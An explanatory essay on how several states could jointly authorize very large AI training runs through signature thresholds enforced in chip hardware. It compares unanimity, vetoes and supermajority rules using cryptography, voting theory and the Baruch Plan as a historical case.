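# Choosing how many states must approve a large AI training run

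## How several states could jointly authorize AI training

Joint authorization of AI training is a proposal to require approval from several states before a very large training run could start. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it does its task well. People in the field measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it relies on them to report their own figures. Joint authorization would build the limit into the chips, which would stop at an agreed amount of computation unless their owner had loaded enough valid signatures from governments.

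Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states will hesitate to restrict their own developers without good evidence that rivals are doing the same, and that an inspector they would all trust is extremely hard to find. They propose that a security device inside each chip, with a design anyone can examine, do the checking instead. They treat multi-state approval of large runs as a fallback if other measures fail to calm the rivalry.

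Nobody has built a scheme for states to jointly authorize AI training. Any such scheme would have to specify how many of the n parties holding signing keys must sign to approve a run. Requiring all of them to sign lets any one party stop a run, while requiring only a few lets those few go ahead over everyone else's objections.

### One request, seven keys

As a hypothetical example, suppose seven keyholders, each a state or a group of states acting as one, have agreed that any job larger than 10²⁶ FLOP needs signatures from five of them. A developer that wants to start a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP sends all seven a request listing the chips, the amount of computation, the dates and any safety conditions the keyholders require. Until five have signed, the chips can run jobs within the limit but not this one.

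This is an m-of-n rule: at least m of the n keyholders must sign, and m is the threshold. (Engineers often write k-of-n or t-of-n for the same thing.)

A signing key is a long secret number paired with a public key, which anyone may see and every chip in the scheme stores. To sign a request, a government runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and then combines the fingerprint with its secret key to produce the signature. A chip can check that the signature matches both the fingerprint and the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. If the developer later changes 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ in the request, the fingerprint changes too, and the old signatures no longer match.

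*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the counting step in a few lines of pseudocode. The program takes a file's fingerprint, a list of signatures, a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the required number of signatures. It goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list. It also skips any from a signer it has already counted, so that one government cannot be counted twice. It checks the rest against the public keys and accepts the file as soon as it has counted enough valid signatures. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file. Petrie and Aarne wrote this for updates to the firmware, the chip's built-in software, but the same check could be used for a licence for a single training run, because it does not depend on what the file contains.

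### Splitting one key into shares

The simple method is to count separate signatures. Another is to split one cryptographic key among the seven keyholders, so that none of them has the whole key.

Joint authorization could use secret sharing, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for this in 1979. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three holders receives one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but one alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

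For example, suppose the scheme uses arithmetic modulo 11, where counting returns to 0 after 10. The secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, with the slope 3 picked at random by the person who set up the scheme. The holders at x = 1, 2 and 3 receive the values 10, 2 and 5. If the first and third holders combine their values, they can see that two steps along the line go from 10 to 5. Twice the slope is therefore −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 3, and one step back from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, so the share gives its holder no information about the secret.

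For a general threshold m, a polynomial takes the place of the line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (modulo a large prime)

Here s is the secret, and the coefficients a₁ to aₘ₋₁ are random. Any m points determine the polynomial and therefore s, but with m − 1 points, every value of s remains equally possible. A 5-of-7 rule uses a polynomial of degree four and seven distributed points on it.

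With plain secret sharing, once five holders pool their shares, somebody has the complete key and can sign anything with it from then on. A threshold signature scheme avoids this because each holder uses its own share to make a partial signature, and the partial signatures combine into one signature for the group without anyone reassembling the key. *FedPoP* (2025), which applies the technique to machine learning across many participants, defines a scheme in which key generation gives each signer its own signing key and the group a single verification key, and signatures can be combined only if there are at least the threshold number of them. The chip then needs to store one public key instead of the seven that the simple method needs.

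A plain list of separate signatures looks like a better choice for states than a threshold signature. Threshold signatures hide who signed, and governments would probably want to know. Petrie and Aarne think it may be useful to have evidence of which updates a particular party did and did not sign. A separate signature proves that a state signed, but proving that a state did not sign is much harder and would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key. Separate signatures also make the threshold easy to change, because it is just a number in the chip's rules, whereas changing it with a shared key would require new shares. Petrie and Aarne also want signatures that quantum computers cannot break, and efficient threshold versions of these are still largely a research topic.

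Checking several signatures also takes little time. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a working check of this type for software packages that robots install. On a batch of 1,000 packages, verifying three separate signatures took 2.46 times as long as verifying one. For a training run that lasts months, the added time would be negligible compared with the time five governments would take to decide.

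### What happens inside the chip

Signatures can control training only if the chip's owner cannot bypass the device that checks them. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor enforces a ruleset, which is the set of restrictions that apply until the keyholders sign new ones.

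The guarantee processor must also detect when a run has passed the limit, even though each chip in a large cluster does only a small part of the work. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which every guarantee processor logs the operations its own chip has performed and attaches the log to any data it sends to another chip. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each source so that it does not count the same work twice. The total is the amount of computation that could have contributed to the data. With a million sources, the log would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange.

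A developer could try to get around the approval requirement by stopping at 10²⁶ FLOP, saving the partly trained model, and loading it again as if it were new data from outside. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne would delay the loading of any outside data that no auditor has vouched for. With a three-month delay at each restart, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in steps of 10²⁶ would take at least 30 months.

The signed permission is a licence, which Petrie and colleagues would limit in time. It could cover a whole class of activities or one specific run. They leave open whether it must be signed by any one government from a set, a majority of them, or all. The time limit matters because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block an order to stop. In their view, withholding the next licence is the only reliable way to shut the chip off remotely.

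The keyholders have to choose beforehand what the chip does by default when a licence lapses. It could stop entirely. In one scheme from the research institute RAND, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Or it could revert to what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, which always permits small jobs and jobs known to be safe.

### Five can authorize, three can block

If each of n keyholders has one vote, any m of them can authorize a training run. The smallest group that can block authorization has n − m + 1 members, because that leaves only m − 1 others to approve. With n = 7 and m = 5, three keyholders can block a run, since only four are left.

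| Rule | Signatures needed to authorize | Keyholders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 1 | 7 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so each extra signature required makes the blocking group one smaller. Under unanimity, in the last row, the blocking group is one keyholder, so each of the seven has a veto. Under 5-of-7, no single keyholder has a veto, but any of 35 groups of three could stop a run, and any of 21 groups of five could authorize it.

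The chip only counts signatures, so a government that objects has the same effect on the count as one that is still reading the request or has lost its key. Three governments that can block a training run can therefore do so by doing nothing. The risk of lost or stolen keys is one practical reason not to require every key.

### Five different acts

Approving a run is only one of the things that keyholders might have to sign for. A working scheme would involve at least these:

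- approving a single training run;
- changing the ruleset, for example lowering the limit or adding a compulsory safety test;
- renewing a ruleset that is about to expire;
- halting a run that has already started;
- changing the threshold itself, or the list of who holds keys.

Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three keyholders can block a decision, but how much power this gives them depends on the decision. They can make one developer wait by refusing to approve a run, or keep the old rules in force by refusing to change the ruleset.

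Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months or so or stop working. If each update needs five signatures, three keyholders who decline to sign could shut down every chip in the scheme within about three months. A baseline ruleset would reduce the harm, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little for the keyholders to govern, while a very strict one is hardly better than none. Also, nobody could reliably fix a security flaw in the baseline unless the chips' users cooperated.

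In practice, keyholders halt a run by not renewing its licence, because an owner can block a stop order. Renewal needs five of the seven signatures, so three keyholders can prevent it. If a halt instead required a stop order with five signatures, three keyholders could keep a run going against the wishes of the other four. Refusing renewal takes effect only when the current licence expires, so a developer with two months left on a licence can keep training for those two months. Shorter licences would reduce the wait but create more work for everyone who has to issue and load them.

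The power to change the threshold overrides all the other approval rules. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change which parties approve later updates and how many votes each kind of update needs. If a treaty required all seven signatures for a training run but only five for an amendment, each keyholder would formally have a veto over runs, but any five could vote to remove it. They could also remove the other two as keyholders.

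Much of the published analysis concerns rule changes, with little on single runs. Petrie and Aarne's counting program authorizes updates. In an appendix on agreements that work through rulesets, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses supermajorities (thresholds above one half and below unanimity), a special class of approvers and the expiry of updates. The reason for this emphasis is that a ruleset would generally bind everyone alike, as Petrie and colleagues observe, so whoever controls it cannot easily single out one actor, whereas a licence for one run is a decision about one developer and, usually, one country. An argument for a certain threshold for rule changes may therefore fail for single runs.

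In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four would require an authority's approval before a training run. Their comparison covers technical enforcement, not institutions, so it does not record how many states would have to agree before an authority could approve a run.

### How much of this exists

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Ansari rated multiparty control of training runs as speculative, found no prototype, and listed open questions, including how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond in time, who selects the signatories, and how much delay approval would add.

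That rating applies to the whole assembly, and some parts are further along. Checking signatures is routine. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already carries keys from the factory and verifies signed firmware when it starts. Ansari considers licences that build on such commercial features a near-term prospect. Licences that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still need research, and so do the guarantee processor and tamper-resistant counting of FLOP. The hardware is weakest against a determined government, which is the adversary that a scheme between states has to assume.

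Time is a further obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimate that chips with the hardware built in would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Parts added to existing chips might be ready sooner, and Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready within one to three years, but such parts may also be easier for an attacker to remove.

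The choice of m affects only training runs that need permission, and the scheme covers only the chips inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that controls on monitored chips will hold up fairly well as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, and that the search for hidden chips will fail first. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds the possibility that developers will learn to spread one dangerous run across many clusters, each small enough to need no permission. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but that would require more intrusive tracking.

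### Where diplomacy stands

The two leading AI powers are far from jointly authorizing training runs. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI and include a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up an incident notification system, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Beijing opposed the limits, according to Global Times' *Xi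 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them. The terms made public so far give neither state a say over the other's training runs. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

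## The case for requiring every major state to sign

Aarne and Petrie propose that a few powerful keyholders, whom they call approvers, must all sign any change to the rules on AI chips. The manufacturer would load the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor while assembling the chip.

Smaller states would have little reason to join a scheme that gave them no say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver. For example, the approvers might be the United States, China, the European Union and a group of forty smaller states. Both n and m would then be four. The forty would have to agree on how to use their one signature, and none would have its own veto unless the group's rules gave it one.

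The design depends on keeping the number of approvers small. A larger and more varied set makes it harder for any group to push through rules that serve its own politics, but it also slows every change, which matters because AI moves fast. A new restriction needs the consent of every approver, including the one least worried about the risk, so each added approver makes it more likely that someone will see no need for it.

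### Why major states would want a veto

The main reason is that states fear how the other keyholders might use their votes. Under a 5-of-7 rule, five states could adopt a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by a sixth. Aarne and Petrie think the five might do this because of a political disagreement, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. A chip can check signatures, but there is no clear way to make it check that a rule is neutral. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect any major state to negotiate for enough votes to block new rules on its own, which amounts to a veto.

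A baseline ruleset would make being outvoted less dangerous, because a state that disliked the new rules could let its chips revert to the baseline. But the baseline would not allow frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept that restriction indefinitely.

A veto could also reassure states that are behind in AI. A state with a strong military and a weak AI industry may feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it. If nobody can change the rules on the chips without that state's signature, it has a lasting say in how its rivals use AI and does not have to rely on their promises.

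Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a veto over AI development could be desirable in itself. Frontier AI could affect everyone, and possibly whether humanity survives, so one could reasonably require all major stakeholders to consent before it goes ahead. They think this would be more feasible if the veto applied only to research chips, and not to chips that run finished models. The latter would follow a baseline ruleset that prevents their use for research, so a deadlock would delay new models without switching off services that people already use. They concede that such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

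Another argument for requiring consent is that it guards against honest mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want the best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows its own judgment, the action happens more often than it should, because only one agent has to overestimate its value. This is a good reason not to let any single state authorize a dangerous training run, but it doesn't show that every state must agree, since a majority rule would also stop a single state that overestimated the run's value.

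*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper (2024) on controlling AI through its hardware, is much warier of vetoes. It describes digital "votes" and "vetoes" over training runs as a speculative measure that only extreme scenarios might justify, and warns that they could concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party with a veto. Keyholders would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and some of those details would be commercially sensitive. If approval had to be unanimous, the developer would have to satisfy its country's main rival too. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, might help with some of this.

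### Unanimous approval of single runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a unanimity rule for each frontier training run. The chips would start only after all parties had cryptographically approved the workload, an arrangement Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto".

This is one of several chip features in Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, under which states would get advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. Its immediate purpose is to discourage smuggling, since a stolen chip is of little use without the approvals. Only a few states that dominate the chip supply chain would need to participate actively, such as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These are all allies, and Belfield considers a joint AI project between the United States and China neither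 feasible nor desirable. The proposal therefore gives little reason to think rivals would accept vetoes over each other's training runs.

Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly the opposite rule for the licences that keep chips running. A signature from any one of a set of major states could be enough for a licence, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled. Their two suggestions are consistent because both protect a state from restrictions that others want to impose on it, whereas Belfield's rule protects a state from training runs that others want to carry out.

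### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

A more formal argument for unanimity comes from economics. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, wanted to explain why bodies such as NATO decide by unanimity when most voting theory favours some kind of majority rule. An older defence of unanimity is that only it guarantees that no member loses from a decision. But a state that expects to take part in many decisions might prefer a majority rule, accepting some losses in return for larger gains elsewhere. Maggi and Morelli point out that this reasoning assumes the losers will obey, which a sovereign government can refuse to do.

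In their model, n states face a series of proposals. Each proposal works only if every state takes part, as with a common tariff that one member could undermine. If they all do, each receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a supporter θ_L, which is less than B, and an opponent θ_H, which is more than B. Each state knows only its own cost, so the states vote to find out how many support the proposal. They choose the voting rule before any of them knows which side it will be on, so they all want the rule with the highest average payoff.

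If someone could enforce the result, the best threshold would be the smallest number of supporters whose gains outweigh the opponents' losses:

m* = n × (θ_H − B) / (θ_H − θ_L), rounded up

This is usually less than n. Without enforcement, an outvoted state has to decide whether to obey. Disobeying saves it θ_H − B now, but cooperation then collapses and it loses its share of the gains from all later decisions. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. If U(m) is a state's average payoff per round under threshold m, an outvoted state obeys when

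θ_H − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(m)

δ/(1 − δ) equals δ + δ² + δ³ + …, so the right-hand side is the present value of all future rounds. Patience raises δ, as do stable governments, which make future gains more certain, and frequent decisions, which bring those gains closer.

Under unanimity no state is outvoted, so the rule holds at any δ. Maggi and Morelli show that states should use m* if δ is high enough for outvoted states to obey, and unanimity if it is not. A threshold between the two never helps. Raising it from five to six of seven, for example, leaves an outvoted state just as tempted to disobey and also blocks some worthwhile decisions.

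### A numerical example

Suppose there are three states, with B = 10, θ_L = 4 and θ_H = 14. A supporter gains 6 from a proposal and an opponent loses 4. The formula gives 3 × 4/10 = 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so requiring approval from two of the three states would be the best rule if someone could enforce it.

Suppose also that each state is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. All three support it one time in eight, for a total gain of 18. Exactly two support it three times in eight, for a total gain of 12 − 4 = 8. The average payoffs per state per round are:

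- under 2-of-3, (18 × 1/8 + 8 × 3/8) / 3 = 1.75;
- under unanimity, 6 × 1/8 = 0.75.

The 2-of-3 rule is worth 1.75 per round to each state, more than twice the 0.75 from unanimity, provided outvoted states comply. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, future rounds are worth 9 × 1.75 = 15.75 to an outvoted state, so it accepts a loss of 4. With δ = 0.6, they are worth only 1.5 × 1.75, or about 2.6, so it refuses and the proposal fails. Below δ ≈ 0.70, the states do better with unanimity.

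Maggi and Morelli find several other conditions that help majority rule to hold, including similar preferences among the states. States that usually agree would lose little by requiring unanimity, but their agreement also makes the organization more valuable, which gives an outvoted state more reason to stay. In the example, suppose all three states support a proposal three times in eight and exactly two support it one time in eight, with opposition following the same pattern. The average payoff under 2-of-3 rises to about 2.58, and the δ needed falls to about 0.61.

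Majority rule is also easier to sustain when the stakes are low. With δ = 0.8 and the original preferences, the future is worth 7 to a state. It would obey a vote that left it 4 worse off, but not a rare one that left it 10 worse off, even if the two winners together gained 12. For intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement in the model is unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority rule for the rest. Maggi and Morelli compare this with the European Union, which decided most issues by some form of majority but kept unanimity for matters such as foreign policy and the admission of new members.

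The winners could also pay the loser. With δ = 0.6, the outvoted state needs about 1.4 more to make obeying worthwhile, and the two winners could pay it 0.7 each. But nobody can force the winners to pay, either, and a supporter may be tempted to vote no to collect the money. If δ is low enough, unanimity is still the best rule.

An AI authorization scheme would probably meet few of the conditions for majority rule. There might be only a few very large training runs a year, the stakes would be high, and the United States and China would often disagree about whose runs should go ahead. On these assumptions, unanimity is the better rule in Maggi and Morelli's model, at least at first. The model also predicts that organizations may move from unanimity to majority rule as they gain opportunities to expand, but will not move back. Maggi and Morelli cite the European Union and the international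 standards body ISO as having moved in this direction.

The model treats all states as equal before they vote, which poorly describes the states that would hold keys. Maggi and Morelli expect that if some members were more powerful, the best rule would sometimes give a veto only to those members, because they have less to lose if the organization breaks up. Such a rule would closely resemble a scheme with a few major approvers, but Maggi and Morelli do not prove this intuition. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) works out a version with unequal states. In that version, the best rule that holds without enforcement can be weighted voting, and under some conditions it resembles the UN Security Council, with voting power for only some members. Inequality between states is therefore not enough to justify unanimity.

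### Most cautious or most risk-tolerant

Unanimity has opposite effects on approving runs and on tightening the rules. For example, three states might agree on how likely a training run is to cause a catastrophe but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In this invented example, state A accepts up to 1%, B up to 3% and C up to 10%, and each state approves a run if the risk is within its limit. The chips also enforce a ceiling on risk for all runs, currently 15%. The states can lower this ceiling, and each approves a lower one if it is not below the state's own limit.

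| Signatures required | Riskiest run they can approve | Strictest ceiling they can adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 1% | 10% |

If all three states must approve each run, A decides, and it can block a run with a 2% risk that B and C would allow. If all three must approve a tighter ceiling on risk, C decides, and the ceiling can fall no lower than 10%. If only two of the three must approve, B decides in both cases.

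So two schemes that both require every signature can allow very different amounts of risk. Belfield's rule requires everyone to approve every run, so the limit in this example would be 1%. The limit would be 10% under a ruleset like the one Aarne and Petrie describe, where runs that comply with the rules need no further approval. They acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant approver would dominate the risk tolerance of the whole system.

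In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz discuss Arild Underdal's law, which holds that the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what states can do together. They note that the law is meant for decisions by unanimity. It also assumes that each state goes its own way if they fail to agree, but Hovi and Sprinz observe that in practice an existing arrangement often continues.

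With chips, the existing arrangement would be whatever ruleset they already enforce. If the ceiling in the example were 5%, C would refuse to lower it, and A and B would refuse to raise it. Under unanimity, any ceiling between 1% and 10% would stay where it was until somebody's limit changed, so the choice of the first ruleset could matter more than anything the keyholders decided later. (An expiry date would change this by forcing them to act.)

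The first ruleset could also be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a major AI incident might persuade states to ban all computation above a moderate size and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Each exception would need A's signature, so unanimity over rule changes would favour the most cautious state, as it does for single runs. Which state unanimity favours depends on whether the chips allow or forbid a run when the keyholders cannot agree.

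The example also assumes that a state judges every run by the same standard. But a government might accept a 5% risk from its own country's developer and refuse a 1% risk from a rival's, or refuse in order to get something in return. If every major state did this, a unanimity rule could block runs that all of them considered safe enough.

### If the chips enforce the rules

Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity depends on outvoted states being free to disobey. Chips that enforce a ruleset would take away some of this freedom. If two states adopted a lower limit over the objection of a third, the third state's chips would still block larger runs. The states could then use the threshold m*, however impatient they were. In the numerical example, they would receive 1.75 per round instead of 0.75. With reliable enforcement, unanimity is the best rule in the model only when even supporters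 gain very little from a proposal.

But the chips cannot make a state join. Suppose one of the three states expects to oppose every proposal, while the other two each independently support half of them. Under 2-of-3, a proposal passes one time in four and the first state loses 4 each time, for an average loss of 1 per round. It might still join if it could ignore the votes it lost, but if the chips forced it to obey, it would do better to stay out unless it had a veto. This is close to the fear that Aarne and Petrie attribute to major states. Better enforcement makes majority rule easier to maintain among members, but it also makes a veto more important to a state deciding whether to join.

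Although chips can block a forbidden run, they cannot make a government tolerate an approved one. A state that lost a vote over a rival's training run could respond with sanctions or sabotage, or start making chips without the restrictions. Aarne and Petrie think that states able to produce their own chips could leave the agreement gradually by doing this, which would give the others time to react. No state currently has the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders.

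Enforcement may also turn out to be weaker than it sounds. Ansari recommends that governance hardware be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that inspectors could tell if someone had interfered with a chip. Nuclear inspections work on a similar principle. A determined state could still break the rules and get caught, and the other states would then have to decide how to punish it. That is much closer to the situation Maggi and Morelli describe, so their case for unanimity would regain much of its force.

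A state that secretly broke the restrictions could use a veto to make matters worse. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that finds a flaw allowing it to free many of its own chips, and then refuses to sign any change to the ruleset. Everyone else's chips would remain restricted. Under a supermajority rule, the other states could change the ruleset without that government's signature.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of an AI race to estimate when a state would be tempted to cheat like this. The value of continued cooperation is 1, winning the race is worth W, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p is the first cheater's chance of winning if it does not, cheating pays when

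W × (1 − d) × p > 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state would need p above about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep p well below that if the chips only reported what they were doing, because the other states could abandon the limits as soon as they caught someone cheating. Chips that enforce a ruleset would slow that response, so p could be higher. If changing the rules required every signature, including the cheater's, the other states would have to get around the restrictions on their own chips before they could catch up.

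## The case for a supermajority without vetoes

A supermajority rule is meant to stop any single state from blocking a decision that most of the others support, whether that state is cheating, bargaining for favours or simply disagreeing. Under a 7-of-9 rule, seven keyholders could tighten the ruleset or approve a training run over the objections of the other two.

Aarne and Petrie discuss this as the main alternative to their small group of approvers. They would let states hold different numbers of votes, and they think a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for itself. (They give the number of votes needed to block a decision as n − m, which is one too few.)

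### Decision costs and exploitation costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic method for choosing a threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule someone would want for a group before knowing what the group would have to decide. The harm a member expects from decisions that the others make against its will falls as the threshold rises, and disappears under unanimity. But the time and effort of reaching agreement rise with the threshold, and rise fastest near unanimity, where the last few members know that nothing can happen without them. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

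In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), Posner and Sykes apply this reasoning to states and call the two costs exploitation costs and decision costs. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) quotes their summary that a higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer of them.

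The following table illustrates the case of nine keyholders with invented numbers. The exploitation cost is 6 units for each keyholder that the rest could outvote. Decision costs start at 2 units for five signatures and double with each further signature.

| Signatures required | Keyholders the rest can outvote | Exploitation cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
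| 6 of 9 | 3 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The total cost is lowest at seven signatures. Each extra signature reduces the exploitation cost by 6 units, so it is worth requiring if it adds less than 6 to the decision cost. The seventh adds 4 and the eighth adds 8. If the exploitation cost were 12 units per keyholder, the best threshold would be eight signatures, and above 16 units it would be all nine.

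The method favours a supermajority only when the burden of winning over the last one or two states outweighs the harm of overruling them. A country with leading AI developers would probably consider being overruled much more harmful than a country with none would, so the two could choose different thresholds even if they agreed about everything else.

There is some evidence that unanimity makes organizations less effective. In a survey cited by Forethought, people who worked at international organizations thought that organizations that decided by consensus were worse at solving problems. The survey measured opinion, though, and organizations that need consensus may also have harder problems.

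The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1975 that this kind of analysis makes unanimity look safer than it is. Circumstances can get worse while a rule stays the same, and under unanimity one member can prevent the others from responding. Unanimity eliminates exploitation only if doing nothing harms nobody. That would be a poor assumption for AI chips, since rules that were strict enough when the states signed them could become too lax as developers learned to train more dangerous models with less computation.

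But the same theory gives reasons to doubt that rival powers would choose a supermajority. Posner and Sykes expect lower thresholds among states with similar interests and those that care more about the future. The United States and China have very different interests in AI. Unanimity is also often the best rule in Maggi and Morelli's model, because nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote.

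Existing organizations roughly fit this pattern. Forethought cites a dataset of about 300 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which smaller organizations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. Forethought calls its overview a rough note and says much of it came from conversations with language models. A body that authorized AI training would probably be small and would certainly deal with security. Majority voting spread first among the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, whose limited powers made states more willing to give up their vetoes.

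Counting signatures also ignores how strongly each state feels. Seven governments that mildly prefer a new rule can impose it on two that expect it to ruin their AI industries. Posner and Sykes think quadratic voting could solve this in theory. Members could buy extra votes at a price equal to the square of the number they bought, so one vote would cost 1 unit and three would cost 9. A state with much to lose could then outvote several that cared only a little. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new or unusual for international organizations to adopt soon.

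### When states do not know who will be outvoted

Aarne and Petrie base most of their analysis on vetoes, but they see one advantage in giving them up. A supermajority could restrain a state that was gaining too much power through AI, whereas a veto would protect that state. They suggest that states might accept this if they were unsure enough which of them would need restraining.

A simple calculation shows how such uncertainty could make a supermajority attractive. Suppose that each of nine keyholders is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. For any one of them, the chances of the two unwelcome outcomes are:

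| Rule | A proposal it opposes passes | A proposal it supports fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 7 of 9 | 1.8% | 42.8% |
| 9 of 9 | 0% | 49.8% |

If all nine states gave up their vetoes and moved to 7-of-9, 1.8% of all proposals would pass despite any given state's opposition. In return, an additional 7% of all proposals would pass with that state's support. The gains would be about four times as frequent as the losses, so each state would prefer 7-of-9 unless a decision it opposed harmed it more than about four times as much as a decision it supported benefited it.

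Real governments know more about their position than this argument assumes. The United States and China both have leading AI developers, so each can guess that a new restriction would fall heavily on it. Votes are also not independent if allies usually sign together. A state that expected to be in the minority every time would get almost none of the benefit in the second column. The argument is more persuasive for states that might have strong AI industries in ten years or might need protection from someone else's.

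Limits on what a majority could do would make losing a vote less frightening. Chips cannot check that a ruleset is fair to every state, but Aarne and Petrie think chips could more easily enforce a ratchet, under which the first ruleset would be strict and later ones could only loosen it. Manufacturers could achieve a similar effect by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A majority could then no longer impose new restrictions on an unwilling state, but it also could not respond to newly discovered dangers or force anyone to fix a security flaw, which were good reasons for having a supermajority.

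### The Baruch Plan

Governments have argued before about whether to give up a veto over a dangerous technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, presented the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for controlling atomic energy. The commission's twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada.

Under the plan, a new international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the others. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge with the authority. Most of the plan came from a report that a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written earlier that year. Baruch added demands that any state breaking the rules be punished swiftly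 and that no state be able to veto the punishment.

The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block enforcement measures, including measures against itself. Baruch wanted to remove this veto only in matters of atomic energy.

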